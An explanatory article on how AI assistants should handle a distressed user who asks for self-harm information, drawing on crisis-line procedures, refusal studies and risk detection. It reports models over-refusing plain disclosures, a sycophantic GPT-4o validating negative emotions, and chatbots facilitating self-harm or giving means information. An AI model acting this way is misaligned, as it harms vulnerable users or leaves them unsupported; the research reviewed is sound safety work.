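# How AI assistants should respond when a distressed user asks for something they must refuse

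## The conflict between supporting a person and refusing a request

People use general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for homework, code and recipes, and also to talk about debt, grief and thoughts of suicide. The companies that build these assistants forbid them to give certain kinds of help, including help carrying out self-harm. When a person in distress asks for such help, the assistant has to support the person and refuse the request in the same reply.

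In this composite case, a man writes to an assistant late at night that he has lost his job and that his family would be better off without him. He then asks what dose of a medicine he has in the house is dangerous.

A pharmacist might answer the last question several times a day, but it reads differently after the man's sentence about his family. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein et al., 2026) explains that psychologists call the belief that others would be better off without oneself "perceived burdensomeness", and that the interpersonal theory of suicide counts it among the contributors to suicidal desire. Still, the man has not written that he wants to die, and he may be clearing out a cabinet that his children can reach. The assistant has to reply without knowing why he is asking.

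### Where refusals come from

A content policy is a developer's written statement of how people may use its product and what the model may produce. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, bans the promotion of suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, among other uses, and enforces the ban through both its terms and technical systems. It also publishes a Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behavior.

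In the everyday sense, an assistant refuses when it declines to do what the user asked. Researchers who measure refusal often define it more broadly. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) also counts replies that offer only a disclaimer or a referral to human help, such as a helpline, and replies too generic to engage with the message. A referral that accompanies real engagement does not count. By this definition, an assistant that gave the man only a helpline number would have refused him.

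Developers get models to refuse requests mainly by training them. A language model first learns to continue text from an enormous collection of writing, which doesn't teach it to decline requests. People or other models then write and rate sample replies, and further training makes highly rated replies, including refusals of harmful requests, more likely. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and shift to supportive language. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company also writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe conversations about distress and distinguish good replies from bad ones. Outside experts in mental health and safety review these guides. Because models learn to refuse from examples, they can wrongly refuse a message that merely resembles the ones they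 learned to decline.

Besides training Claude, Anthropic gives it written instructions in a system prompt, a text placed at the start of every conversation in Anthropic's own apps. In one such prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to decline technical details that would enable weapons, however the user frames the request. It adds that if a conversation feels risky, "saying less and giving shorter replies is safer". That advice seems right for a question about explosives, but much less clearly right when a man has just written that his family would be better off without him.

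### Distress with and without a forbidden request

A disclosure is a message in which a user reveals distress, suicidal thoughts or self-harm, whether or not they also ask for something. A message can be a disclosure, contain a forbidden request, do both or do neither.

| | No forbidden request | Forbidden request |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of distress | A teacher asks how schools run suicide-prevention programmes. The assistant answers. | A user who shows no distress asks for self-harm instructions. The assistant declines, and a brief reply costs little. |
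| Distress | The man writes about his job and his family and stops there. The assistant has nothing to decline. | The man adds his question about the medicine. The assistant has to withhold the dose and still respond to him. |

A user's intent is not always clear from their message. Anthropic tests Claude on single messages about suicide and self-harm, including clearly concerning requests, benign ones, and ones whose intent is unclear, such as fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress.

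A request's column in the table also depends on its row. Without his first two statements, the man's question about the medicine would belong in the top left cell, with the teacher's. OpenAI likewise holds that signs of distress can change the meaning of a request that looks ordinary. The man is therefore refused an answer because he was candid, and a user who notices this has a reason to leave the disclosure out next time.

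The conflict is sharpest in the bottom right cell. If the assistant answers in full, it provides means information (details that would help someone injure or kill themselves). If it only declines, a man who may be suicidal has confided in it and been turned away. Goel and colleagues argue that an assistant can firmly refuse to give instructions for self-harm and still discuss what the person has disclosed around the request. The same idea underlies safe completion, in which the assistant withholds the harmful part of a request and helps with the rest.

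In the bottom left cell, the typical failure is over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request or a plea for support because it resembles a harmful request. To measure how often models do this, Goel and colleagues gave eight models 1,504 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit peer-support forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and 1,743 posts from two social-media collections labelled for self-harm. With no added guidance, Phi-4-mini, a small model, refused 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the collection. Llama-3.1-8B refused roughly 10% to 19%, and GPT-4o-mini refused 3% to 7%. The other five almost never refused. Over-refusal of plain disclosures therefore looks like a fault of particular models that developers can avoid.

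Models could avoid refusing and still reply poorly, though. The researchers had another language model check every reply against a list of 29 faults, and it found at least one fault in 18% to 64% of replies to the Reddit posts, depending on the model. The main fault was inattention to what the person had disclosed. When the researchers labelled each Reddit post with the suicide-related themes it contained, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2% of posts, but the share of its replies with a fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. A protocol written with clinicians did help. It told the models how to acknowledge the disclosure, check on immediate safety and offer support. It significantly reduced faults in 22 of 24 comparisons and also cut refusals in the models that refused most. These scores describe only the text of replies to single posts, so they don't show how a suicidal reader would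 have taken those replies.

### Why vulnerability pulls both ways

The man's state raises his need for a warm response. It also narrows what the assistant can safely tell him.

Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 adults in the United States who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Their most common reason for turning to AI, chosen by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Only 40.1% said they had no one they trusted to talk to, so a good number had someone but kept quiet to spare them. A curt refusal may confirm a person's existing belief that they are a burden.

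The assistant may also be the only one to hear from him. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* found that 19.2% of American adolescents and young adults had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and that 63.3% of those users had told nobody they had done so.

The same survey of 202 adults provides part of the case for caution. Participants with suicidal thoughts in the past year reported about as much benefit from AI as the others did, but more harm. The researchers asked whether a chatbot had ever normalised something harmful, discouraged the participant from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. Among participants without active suicidal thoughts, 44.1% reported at least one of these, compared with 66.7% of those with such thoughts and 90.5% of the 21 who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital that year. How much people used AI did not explain the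 difference. Because the survey relied on memory and took place at one point in time, it cannot show whether chatbots behave worse towards people at risk or whether those people notice and remember bad replies more, but in either case assistants have less room for error with them.

These participants also rated seven qualities of a reply on a five-point scale. They rated honesty about uncertainty and limits highest, at 4.46, and emotional warmth lowest, at 3.99. Warmth still scored high, but the ratings give little support to the idea that a distressed user mainly wants the assistant to be agreeable.

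### Two kinds of accommodation

The man's distress puts pressure on the assistant to accommodate him, which it could do in two ways. It could give him its attention by responding to the lost job and the sentence about his family, asking what has happened tonight, and keeping the conversation going. Or it could tell him the dose he asked for. Only telling him the dose would break the policy. For users at risk of self-harm, OpenAI aims both to avoid facilitating harmful acts and to de-escalate and guide people to support in the real world.

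Agreeing with the man should be classed with granting his request, even though it can look like attentiveness. He has told the assistant what he believes about his family as well as asking a question, and an assistant too eager to please him could confirm that belief. OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o with this tendency in April 2025. The company said the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

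In real conversations, chatbots sometimes acknowledge a user's pain without doing anything to discourage self-harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots acknowledged the painful feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9%, about seven messages, they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. The sample is small and comes from a study of conversations that had spiralled into delusion, so the percentages cannot be generalized to ordinary users.

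Treating attention to the person as separate from compliance with the request makes the conflict easier to manage but doesn't remove it. A user who asks a direct question and gets sympathy instead may well feel that the assistant is handling him. Clinicians also sometimes disagree about the right reply. When experts rated model responses for OpenAI, they agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

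### How many people are affected

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often three kinds of concern appear among ChatGPT's weekly users. One is emotional reliance, in which attachment to an assistant displaces a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
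| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users covers explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The man's remark about his family could therefore count towards the second figure but not the first.

OpenAI made the estimates by running a detection system, based on its taxonomies, over real ChatGPT traffic. The conversations it was looking for are so rare that they are hard to count accurately. Suppose that 1,500 of every million users, or 0.15%, show signs of suicidal planning. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of the others will add nearly 10,000 false alarms. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the 1,500. OpenAI acknowledged this trade-off and said that it had to tolerate some false positives.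 It gave no margin of error, warned that the numbers might change materially as its methods improved, and noted that the categories overlap, so adding up the rows would count some people twice.

Even small shares of ChatGPT's users amount to a lot of people. The Decoder, in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, applied the shares to the roughly 800 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. That gave about 1.2 million users a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent, as many with signs of emotional reliance, and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the user base at more than 900 million a week in February, which at an unchanged 0.15% would mean about 1.35 million people. By October 2026, the company gave a figure of 1.2 billion users in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the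 future of AI*, but didn't specify that this was a weekly count. The shares are now more than a year old, and researchers were still citing the 0.15% in November 2026.

A newer, independent estimate varies widely with the definition used. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. It classified 0.21% as real people explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.90%, some 23 times as many, as touching on mental health at all. The higher figure needs some caution because, in a check against human reviewers, the model wrongly flagged about 5% of the conversations unrelated to mental health. That false-alarm rate alone could produce a figure near 4.90%.

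Surveys give much larger numbers because they ask whether a person has ever used a chatbot this way. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* estimates that between 24% and 47% of adults have turned to one for mental health support.

None of these figures separately counts people who, like the man, disclose a plan and also ask for something the assistant must refuse. OpenAI's 0.15% presumably includes some of them, along with others who disclosed a plan and asked for nothing.

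## How crisis lines combine listening with firm limits

Crisis lines are phone, text and chat services for people in acute distress. Their counsellors talk with suicidal people every day and follow rules about what they will and won't do, so their procedures are the nearest human precedent for an assistant's reply to the man who asked about a dose.

The national crisis line in the United States is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 independently run centres that people reach by calling or texting 988. The nonprofit Vibrant Emotional Health administers it with federal money. According to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), the line has received 23.3 million contacts since it adopted the 988 number in July 2022. It was previously called the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, and much of the research on its calls dates from that time.

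### A call from opening to follow-up

Counsellors at the 988 Lifeline work from its *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) and the supplemental guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*. Suppose the man from the composite case phones 988 instead of writing to an assistant.

The counsellor starts by connecting with the caller and letting him talk about the lost job, which 988 calls active engagement. This matters because the counsellor needs his cooperation to find out how much danger he is in and to agree on a way to keep him safe.

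Within roughly five minutes, or five to seven messages in a chat, the counsellor should ask whether the caller has had any thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Counsellors may use their own words, but they have to ask everyone, even a caller who has mentioned only a lost job. Asking about the past few days helps because some people will admit to earlier thoughts before they admit to present ones. Asking about self-harm today lets the counsellor find out whether it is safe to keep talking or whether the caller needs help at once.

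If a caller has had suicidal thoughts, the counsellor assesses their safety under four headings. *Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) sets out the research behind these headings.

- Desire covers the wish to die and the states that feed it, such as hopelessness, feeling trapped and feeling like a burden. The man's remark about his family belongs here.
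- Intent covers a plan, preparations and a stated intention to die.
- Capability covers whatever makes an attempt more possible, including earlier attempts, intoxication and means within reach.
- Buffers are things that hold a person back, such as close relationships, a sense of purpose and reasons for living.

Joiner and colleagues point out that suicidal desire is common among callers and, on its own, is a weak sign of immediate danger. Concern rises when the caller also shows intent and capability. The man's question about the dose could be evidence of both, so the counsellor would ask whether he has a plan, when he would act on it and how easily he could get the means.

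The counsellor then tries to put the means out of his reach, perhaps by asking whether someone else in the house could lock the medicine away tonight. Some lines don't go this far. Nightline Association's *Suicide calls*, a guide to how helplines differ, notes that helplines that give such practical advice usually have professional staff.

The counsellor and the man then make a safety plan. 988's version covers warning signs, coping strategies, distractions, personal supports, professional supports and a safe environment. His might record that the thoughts get worse late at night, and name a friend he could ring when they do. Clinicians used to ask patients for a "no-suicide contract" instead, a promise not to act on suicidal thoughts. *Safety Planning* explains that no evidence supports these contracts and that patients may hide such thoughts for fear of disappointing the clinician. A safety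 plan asks for no promise, so the man won't have to admit breaking one if the thoughts return.

At the end of the call, the counsellor sums up what they have agreed and offers a follow-up call where he needs one.

### Why counsellors ask directly

Many people, including doctors, worry that asking someone about suicide might put the idea into their head. In a survey of 103 general practitioners in England, about a third believed that asking could induce thoughts of self-harm.

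Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, checked this belief against 13 papers published between 2001 and 2013. None reported a statistically significant rise in suicidal thoughts among the people questioned. In one experiment, researchers gave 1,172 high-school students a questionnaire about suicide, while 1,170 others answered no sensitive questions. Two days later, the students asked about suicide were less distressed than the others.

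The review is short, and some of its evidence is indirect. Several of the 13 papers tested telephone counselling or a school programme, which involve much more than a question, so the improvements they report may have come from the rest of the programme. Averages can also hide bad reactions. In a study of 63 women with borderline personality disorder and a history of suicide attempts, suicidal feelings rose in 16.4% of assessment sessions and fell in 17.5%. A letter in reply to the review, *Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, objected that researchers can never rule out a participant dying by suicide after taking part, which is true but applies equally to people they never ask.

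Other studies support the review's findings. *Impact of screening for risk of suicide*, a randomised trial in London general practice, concluded that screening people with signs of depression did not appear to make them feel that life is not worth living. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* pooled 18 studies and found that suicidal thoughts fell slightly, by about an eighth of a standard deviation, after people encountered questions or other content about suicide. The evidence that asking does no harm on average is fairly strong, and stronger than the evidence that it helps.

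Counsellors who don't ask about suicide can miss callers at risk. In one study that Joiner and colleagues describe, crisis centres had classed 1,617 callers as distressed but not suicidal. Researchers later reached 801 of them, and 52 said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they called. The centres had not assessed the risk for any of these 52, although 27 said they had told the counsellor about their thoughts.

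Counsellors who regularly answer suicide calls don't always ask about suicide risk. In *Depression stigma and management of suicidal callers*, a survey of counsellors at a telephone emergency service, 26% said they never asked concrete questions about it, or did so only if the caller brought it up. Their service did not require them to ask.

### What happened to the callers

The best evidence of what counsellors do comes from silent monitoring, in which researchers listen to calls without taking part. For *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention* (2007), Mishara and colleagues monitored 2,611 calls to 14 centres in an American network and compared them with recommended practice. Quality varied greatly between centres. The researchers thought the counsellors might have saved some lives, but judged occasional replies unacceptable.

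The counsellors in that study often skipped the assessment. They did not ask 723 of 1,431 crisis callers about suicide. In 159 calls, counsellors knew that the caller was considering suicide and had chosen a means, but they asked only 30 of these callers whether an attempt was already under way.

Callers' moods still often improved during the conversation. By the end, 52.3% were less confused and clearer about their next steps, and 40% were more hopeful. Empathy, respect and working on the problem together were associated with better outcomes, but active listening was not. Suicidal urgency, or how pressing the wish to act was, changed much less. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* reports that it fell for 16% of Mishara's callers, stayed the same for 76% and got worse for 8%.

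A second study, *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (Gould and colleagues, 2007), assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight centres at the start and end of their calls, and interviewed 380 of them again within three weeks. Suicidality fell during the calls, and hopelessness and psychological pain kept falling afterwards. The best predictor of later suicidality was how strongly the caller still intended to die when the call ended. When the interviewers asked an open question about what had helped, 44 of the 380 said the call had stopped them from harming or killing themselves.

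Neither project had a control group of similar people who didn't get through to a counsellor, and it is hard to see how one ethically could. The calls may not have caused all of the improvement, because people tend to call at their worst moment and many would have felt somewhat better three weeks later whatever anyone said to them. Almost two-thirds of Gould's suicidal callers also dropped out before the follow-up interview, and they may have fared worse than those who stayed. More studies of the same kind won't settle how much the calls help. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review, covers nine studies of phone lines, all of which report reduced suicidal distress, but it notes how differently they measured it.

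A later study, *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016), covered only calls in which the counsellor thought the caller was at imminent risk of suicide. In 2012, 132 counsellors at eight centres completed forms on 491 such calls. On 76.4% of the calls, the caller agreed to at least one step to stay safe, such as working on a safety plan or accepting a follow-up call. On 39.1%, the risk fell enough during the conversation that nobody needed to involve emergency services.

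The results differed sharply with how far the caller engaged with the counsellor:

| Outcome | High engagement (351 calls) | Low engagement (121 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Caller agreed to at least one safety step | 87.2% | 49.6% |
| Counsellor intervened without the caller's agreement | 18.2% | 53.7% |
| Risk fell enough to make emergency services unnecessary | 47.3% | 19.0% |

The link held when Gould and colleagues took account of reasons for dying, intoxication, sense of purpose and whether an attempt was in progress. It doesn't prove that engaging a caller lowers risk, because a caller less set on dying may be easier to talk to. The same counsellors also rated both engagement and outcome, and nobody contacted the callers later to check.

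Safety planning has better evidence, because some studies compared people who got it with people who didn't. In 2018, Stanley and colleagues reported on emergency-department patients who made a safety plan and then received follow-up calls. The study included 1,640 patients and found a reduction in suicidal behaviour of about 45%, according to *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*. *Exploring the experiences of mental health professionals* reports that patients who made a safety plan and received calls were also more than twice as likely to engage with mental health services over six months. It describes the study as a cohort comparison, so the groups may have differed from the start. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* wrongly calls the study a randomised trial.

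*Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention*, a later randomised trial, found a similar figure. It enrolled 800 people at risk of suicide in jail and followed the 655 who were released. In the year after release, those who received safety planning and follow-up phone calls had 42% fewer suicide events than those who received enhanced standard care alone. Both studies combined the plan with the calls, so they can't show how much either would achieve alone. An assistant that helps a user fill in a plan but never checks on them again would offer only part of what the researchers tested.

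### What counsellors decline to do

The man's question would put a counsellor in the same position as an assistant. 988's policy has no specific rule for a caller who asks for information about means of suicide, but the rest of the procedure implies an answer. The counsellor's task is to get the medicine out of his reach, and telling him how much of it is dangerous would conflict with that. The counsellor can decline that part and treat the question as a reason to ask more about his plans. Declining takes one sentence of a conversation that may last an hour, and the counsellor's attention stays on him throughout.

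Crisis lines also limit how people use the service. Befrienders (2023), a network of emotional-support centres, reserves the right to end a call or withdraw the service from someone who uses it inappropriately. Samaritans, which runs a helpline in the United Kingdom and Ireland, keeps information about callers partly to prevent inappropriate use, according to its *Privacy statement*.

People who call very often are a harder case, because they may not be abusive but still take up much of a line's capacity. On Australia's Lifeline, 3% of users called 20 or more times a month and accounted for 60% of all calls. Lines respond by rationing calls or by planning support for the person, and little research shows which works better. Samaritans does both. In 2023–24 it created support plans for 149 people, which can include calls from Samaritans. It also told a caller named Timson that restrictions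 on her access could last up to 30 days, the Morning Star reported. Timson needed help at unpredictable times and said she would never call again. Her reaction may not be typical, but it shows how a limit meant to keep a service available can drive away someone who depends on it.

### Sending help without consent

The most serious limit is on the caller's own choice. A counsellor who believes a caller is about to die can request police or an ambulance, whether or not the caller agrees. Crisis lines differ on when to do this.

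988 allows counsellors to send emergency services without a caller's consent only as a last resort. It defines imminent risk as a close connection in time between the caller's present state and actions that could lead to suicide, so that without urgent action the person would probably seriously harm or kill themselves very soon. The counsellor must then look for the least invasive way to keep the caller safe and try to get their cooperation. If the caller still can't or won't act on their own safety, or if an attempt is already in progress, the counsellor must request emergency services with or without consent. A supervisor must be available for advice at all hours. A supervisor also reviews the decision afterwards, ideally within 72 hours, and considers whether a less invasive approach could have worked.

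The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, 988's predecessor, adopted its first rules of this kind after Mishara's team listened to how counsellors handled 33 calls with a suicide attempt in progress. The researchers knew of emergency services being sent in only six. Gould and colleagues later found that, once the rules were in place, counsellors sent emergency services on 76 of 99 such calls.

Samaritans gives more weight to self-determination, the principle that decisions about a caller's life, including whether to end it, belong to the caller. It also promises confidentiality, but may have to share what it knows with police or emergency services if, for example, a child or vulnerable adult is at risk. In 2023–24, by its own count, Samaritans handled 3,790 safeguarding concerns raised by volunteers and made 1,198 referrals to outside bodies such as the ambulance service or police. Both 988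 and Samaritans therefore sometimes act without a caller's agreement. A 988 counsellor must do so if risk is imminent and persuasion fails, while Samaritans lets the caller's decision stand unless an exception applies.

Other crisis lines set the limit differently. Self Injury Support, a British charity, calls 999 if it believes someone is at risk of significant harm or death and that person has told it who and where they are. It always tells the person that it is calling. Staff at helplines for young people, interviewed for *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People*, had no firm consensus on what "imminent" means.

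Critics of 988 object to ever sending police or ambulances without consent. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) draws on help-seekers' experiences, existing research and policy documents to argue for ending the practice. 988 dropped the term "active rescue" for these interventions when it replaced its earlier rules in December 2022, but Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that the new policy was not that different in practice. 988's own researchers have acknowledged part of the objection. The earlier rules made involuntary intervention a last resort because it can stigmatise and traumatise people, and can deter them from seeking help again.

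Vibrant responds that such interventions are rare. Its research director, Christopher Drapeau, told CBS News in *Will 988 call the police?* that they are a last resort, and the article said they involve around 1% of callers. Drapeau's *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (2024) gives the underlying figures. At centres that reported this data between 2019 and 2023, counsellors sent emergency services on 2.0% of nearly two million calls, including cases where the caller agreed.

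That average covers all callers, most of whom are in no immediate danger. Among the 66,209 calls that the same centres classed as imminent risk, counsellors sent help without consent on 24.8% and with consent on 25.3%. In a further 8.4%, responders couldn't find the person. For someone deciding whether to admit to a plan, the one-in-four figure is more relevant than the one-in-a-hundred figure. The share of calls that led to a dispatch also varied by centre, from 0.5% to 8.5% in a 2007 sample of four, though the centres may have had different kinds of callers. These numbers don't show whether involuntary dispatch prevents more deaths than it causes by frightening people away from the line.

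### What carries over to an assistant

988 already works by text and chat, so an AI assistant could follow much of the same conversation. It could listen, ask directly about suicide and help make a plan, in that order, and decline to give a dose in the same way. Asking also means the assistant doesn't have to guess. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* used language analysis to judge how much support people needed, and found that adding an explicit question about suicidality made the judgements significantly better. Some of the evidence that asking is safe comes from written questionnaires, which suggests that the question doesn't have to come from a sympathetic human voice. Nobody in those studies was talking to a chatbot, though, so the evidence is only suggestive.

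Training and supervision are harder for an AI assistant to copy. In the 2016 study, volunteers intervened without the caller's agreement on 42.7% of imminent-risk calls, compared with 23.7% for paid staff. Volunteers averaged 6.6 hours a week on the phones and paid staff 28.5, so practice may explain part of the gap, but Gould and colleagues couldn't separate its effect from that of paid status. A model handles far more conversations than any counsellor, but it doesn't necessarily learn from their outcomes. A counsellor who is unsure can also ask a supervisor during the call, whereas an assistant normally replies without a human watching.

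The outcome figures shouldn't be applied to AI assistants at all. Part of the benefit may come from knowing that another person has stayed up to listen. That could matter a great deal to a man who believes he is a burden, but he might also find it easier to talk to something he can't tire out. The helpline studies can't be used to determine which is true because every caller in them spoke to a human.

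An assistant also can't send an ambulance. If the man wrote that he had already harmed himself, a 988 counsellor could request help even if he refused it, while the assistant would have to persuade him to call for help or wake someone in the house. In a 2023 poll, 41% of American adults feared that contacting 988 would bring the police, so some people may be more candid with an assistant. But because it can't send help, an assistant has fewer ways to recover from a conversation that goes wrong.

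Crisis lines offer the least guidance on long-term use. A counsellor's procedure assumes that the call will end and the caller will leave with a plan for turning to other people. But someone may talk to an assistant every day for months, about work and recipes as well as suicide, and may return an hour after making a safety plan. The closest parallel is people who call crisis lines frequently, and the lines have little evidence about what helps them.

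## How an assistant detects that a user may be at risk

A 988 counsellor asks every caller about suicide within roughly five minutes. An assistant can't ask this of every user who makes an ordinary request, so it has to work out which users may be in danger. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first looked for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and did not search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. To detect risk, the company now uses the user's latest message, earlier messages and conversations, and an estimate of the user's age.

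### Explicit statements and indirect cues

Risk is easiest to detect when a user states it plainly, such as by writing that they intend to kill themselves tonight. The man in the composite case never makes such a clear statement, and an assistant that waited for one would tell him the dose.

Passive ideation, a wish to be dead without an intention to act, is especially easy to miss. Wrigley and Hanson (2026) warn in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* that language models currently overlook it.

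Apparent signs of distress can also be misleading. OpenAI's alignment blog gives the example of a user who wanted help rewording a message asking someone for a gift card. The message mentioned the sender's distress, and a model took this as a sign that the user might be distressed. The user may have been, but requests like this are also common in romance scams.

Two systems can detect these cues. One is the main model, which writes the reply. It reads the man's message together with the earlier conversation. It doesn't normally score his risk, so developers have to infer from its reply which cues it detected.

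A developer can also detect risk with a classifier, a small model, separate from the one that talks to the user, that reads conversations and flags those that match a category such as self-harm risk. It typically produces a score, and the developer chooses how high the score must be to trigger a response, such as a helpline banner in Anthropic's apps. The developer can adjust the classifier without retraining the assistant, and the classifier can flag a risk that the assistant has missed. Some systems also involve people. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that trained reviewers, as well as automated systems, are involved before the company notifies a friend or relative whom an adult user has nominated.

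### How five models handled crisis messages

In *Between Help and Harm* (2026), Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues tested both recognising a crisis and replying to it. They sorted messages into six kinds of crisis (suicidal ideation, self-harm, anxiety crisis, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking behaviour) and used a seventh label for messages that showed no crisis. The messages came from 12 public collections of mental health text, which held about 239,000 messages in total.

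Four experts first labelled 206 of the messages, and any two of them agreed on only 58% to 72%. When one expert saw an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, matched the experts on 73.6% of messages on average, slightly more often than they matched one another. The researchers therefore used it to label a further 2,046 messages, and it labelled 60% of them "no crisis".

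Five models then answered each message three times, with no instructions and no earlier conversation. GPT-4o-mini scored every reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). The research team, which included psychologists, practitioners and people with lived experience, had written the scoring criteria for each category.

| Model | Harmful replies to all messages | Harmful replies to self-harm messages |
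|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.26% | 1.2% at most |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| Grok-4-fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The overall rates look better than they should because most of the messages involved no crisis. The self-harm column is more informative, although it covers only 139 messages. The scores are also less precise than their decimal places make them look. On a sample of replies, GPT-4o-mini's scores were within one point of the human raters' scores 84% of the time, while the two humans were within one point of each other 95% of the time.

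All five models had trouble with indirect messages. Users in distress often ask for information without giving a reason, and the models tended to answer neutrally, sometimes with information about means of self-harm, "rather than probing intent or offering support". Yet models could label the same messages as signs of a crisis, so a model that recognises risk when asked to classify a message may still fail to act on it when answering a user. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest adding a separate system, alongside or ahead of the main model, to detect high-risk situations and trigger a suitable response.

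The study reported scores by type of crisis, not by how direct each message was, so its results don't show how often indirect messages led to failure. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers tested them without the classifiers and instructions that finished products include. Some messages were also too short for a human reader to know why the user was asking, though in a real conversation earlier messages might explain the reason.

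### Earlier messages and earlier conversations

Suppose the man writes about his job and family on Monday, then asks only about the medicine in a new conversation on Thursday. If the assistant can't see Monday's conversation, his question looks as harmless as a parent's.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes safety summaries, which are short, factual notes about earlier context that bears on safety. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They are separate from the memory feature that personalises its replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note, how much earlier context may be relevant and how long ChatGPT should consider it. OpenAI keeps the notes "only for a limited time", but its announcement doesn't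 specify how long that is or whether users can read or correct them.

With a note from Monday, ChatGPT could treat Thursday's question with more caution, even if the man didn't mention his distress in the second conversation.

OpenAI introduced the summaries along with new training on warning signs that build up during a conversation. It tested how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe reply in difficult simulated cases. In long single conversations, performance improved by 50% on suicide and self-harm and by 16% on harm to others. Across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, improved by 39% on suicide and self-harm and by 52% on harm to others. The new training probably explains most of the gains within a single conversation, because the model could already read the earlier messages.

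OpenAI did not publish the rates from which these gains started. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% safe replies to 30%, which would still be alarming, or from 60% to 90%. Because the new rate cannot exceed 100%, a 50% relative gain means the old rate was at most 67%, so ChatGPT must have failed in at least a third of the long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. By the same reasoning, the 39% gain across conversations implies an earlier failure rate of at least 28%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, these minimums would be higher. The company designed the tests to be hard, so none of these figures is a failure rate for everyday use.

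The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy, across more than 4,000 evaluations. The accuracy score suggests that some notes may contain mistakes, which can affect a user's later conversations. OpenAI found that the notes made no meaningful difference to which replies users preferred in ordinary chats. A harder test would involve people whose harmless conversations resemble dangerous ones, such as a novelist writing about a suicide or a nurse who often asks about overdoses, but OpenAI reported no separate results for them.

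### Stated and predicted age

A user's age affects how cautiously an assistant should treat an ambiguous message, though it is not evidence of distress. People can give a false date of birth, so OpenAI also estimates age from behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as how long the account has existed, the times of day when someone is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. A more recent OpenAI help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user discusses.

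If the system estimates that a user may be under 18, or can't tell, ChatGPT applies its teenage protections. Among other things, these reduce depictions of self-harm. Parents who have linked their account to their child's can also receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI said in *Building towards age prediction* that it might also involve the police in rare cases of acute distress among under-18s.

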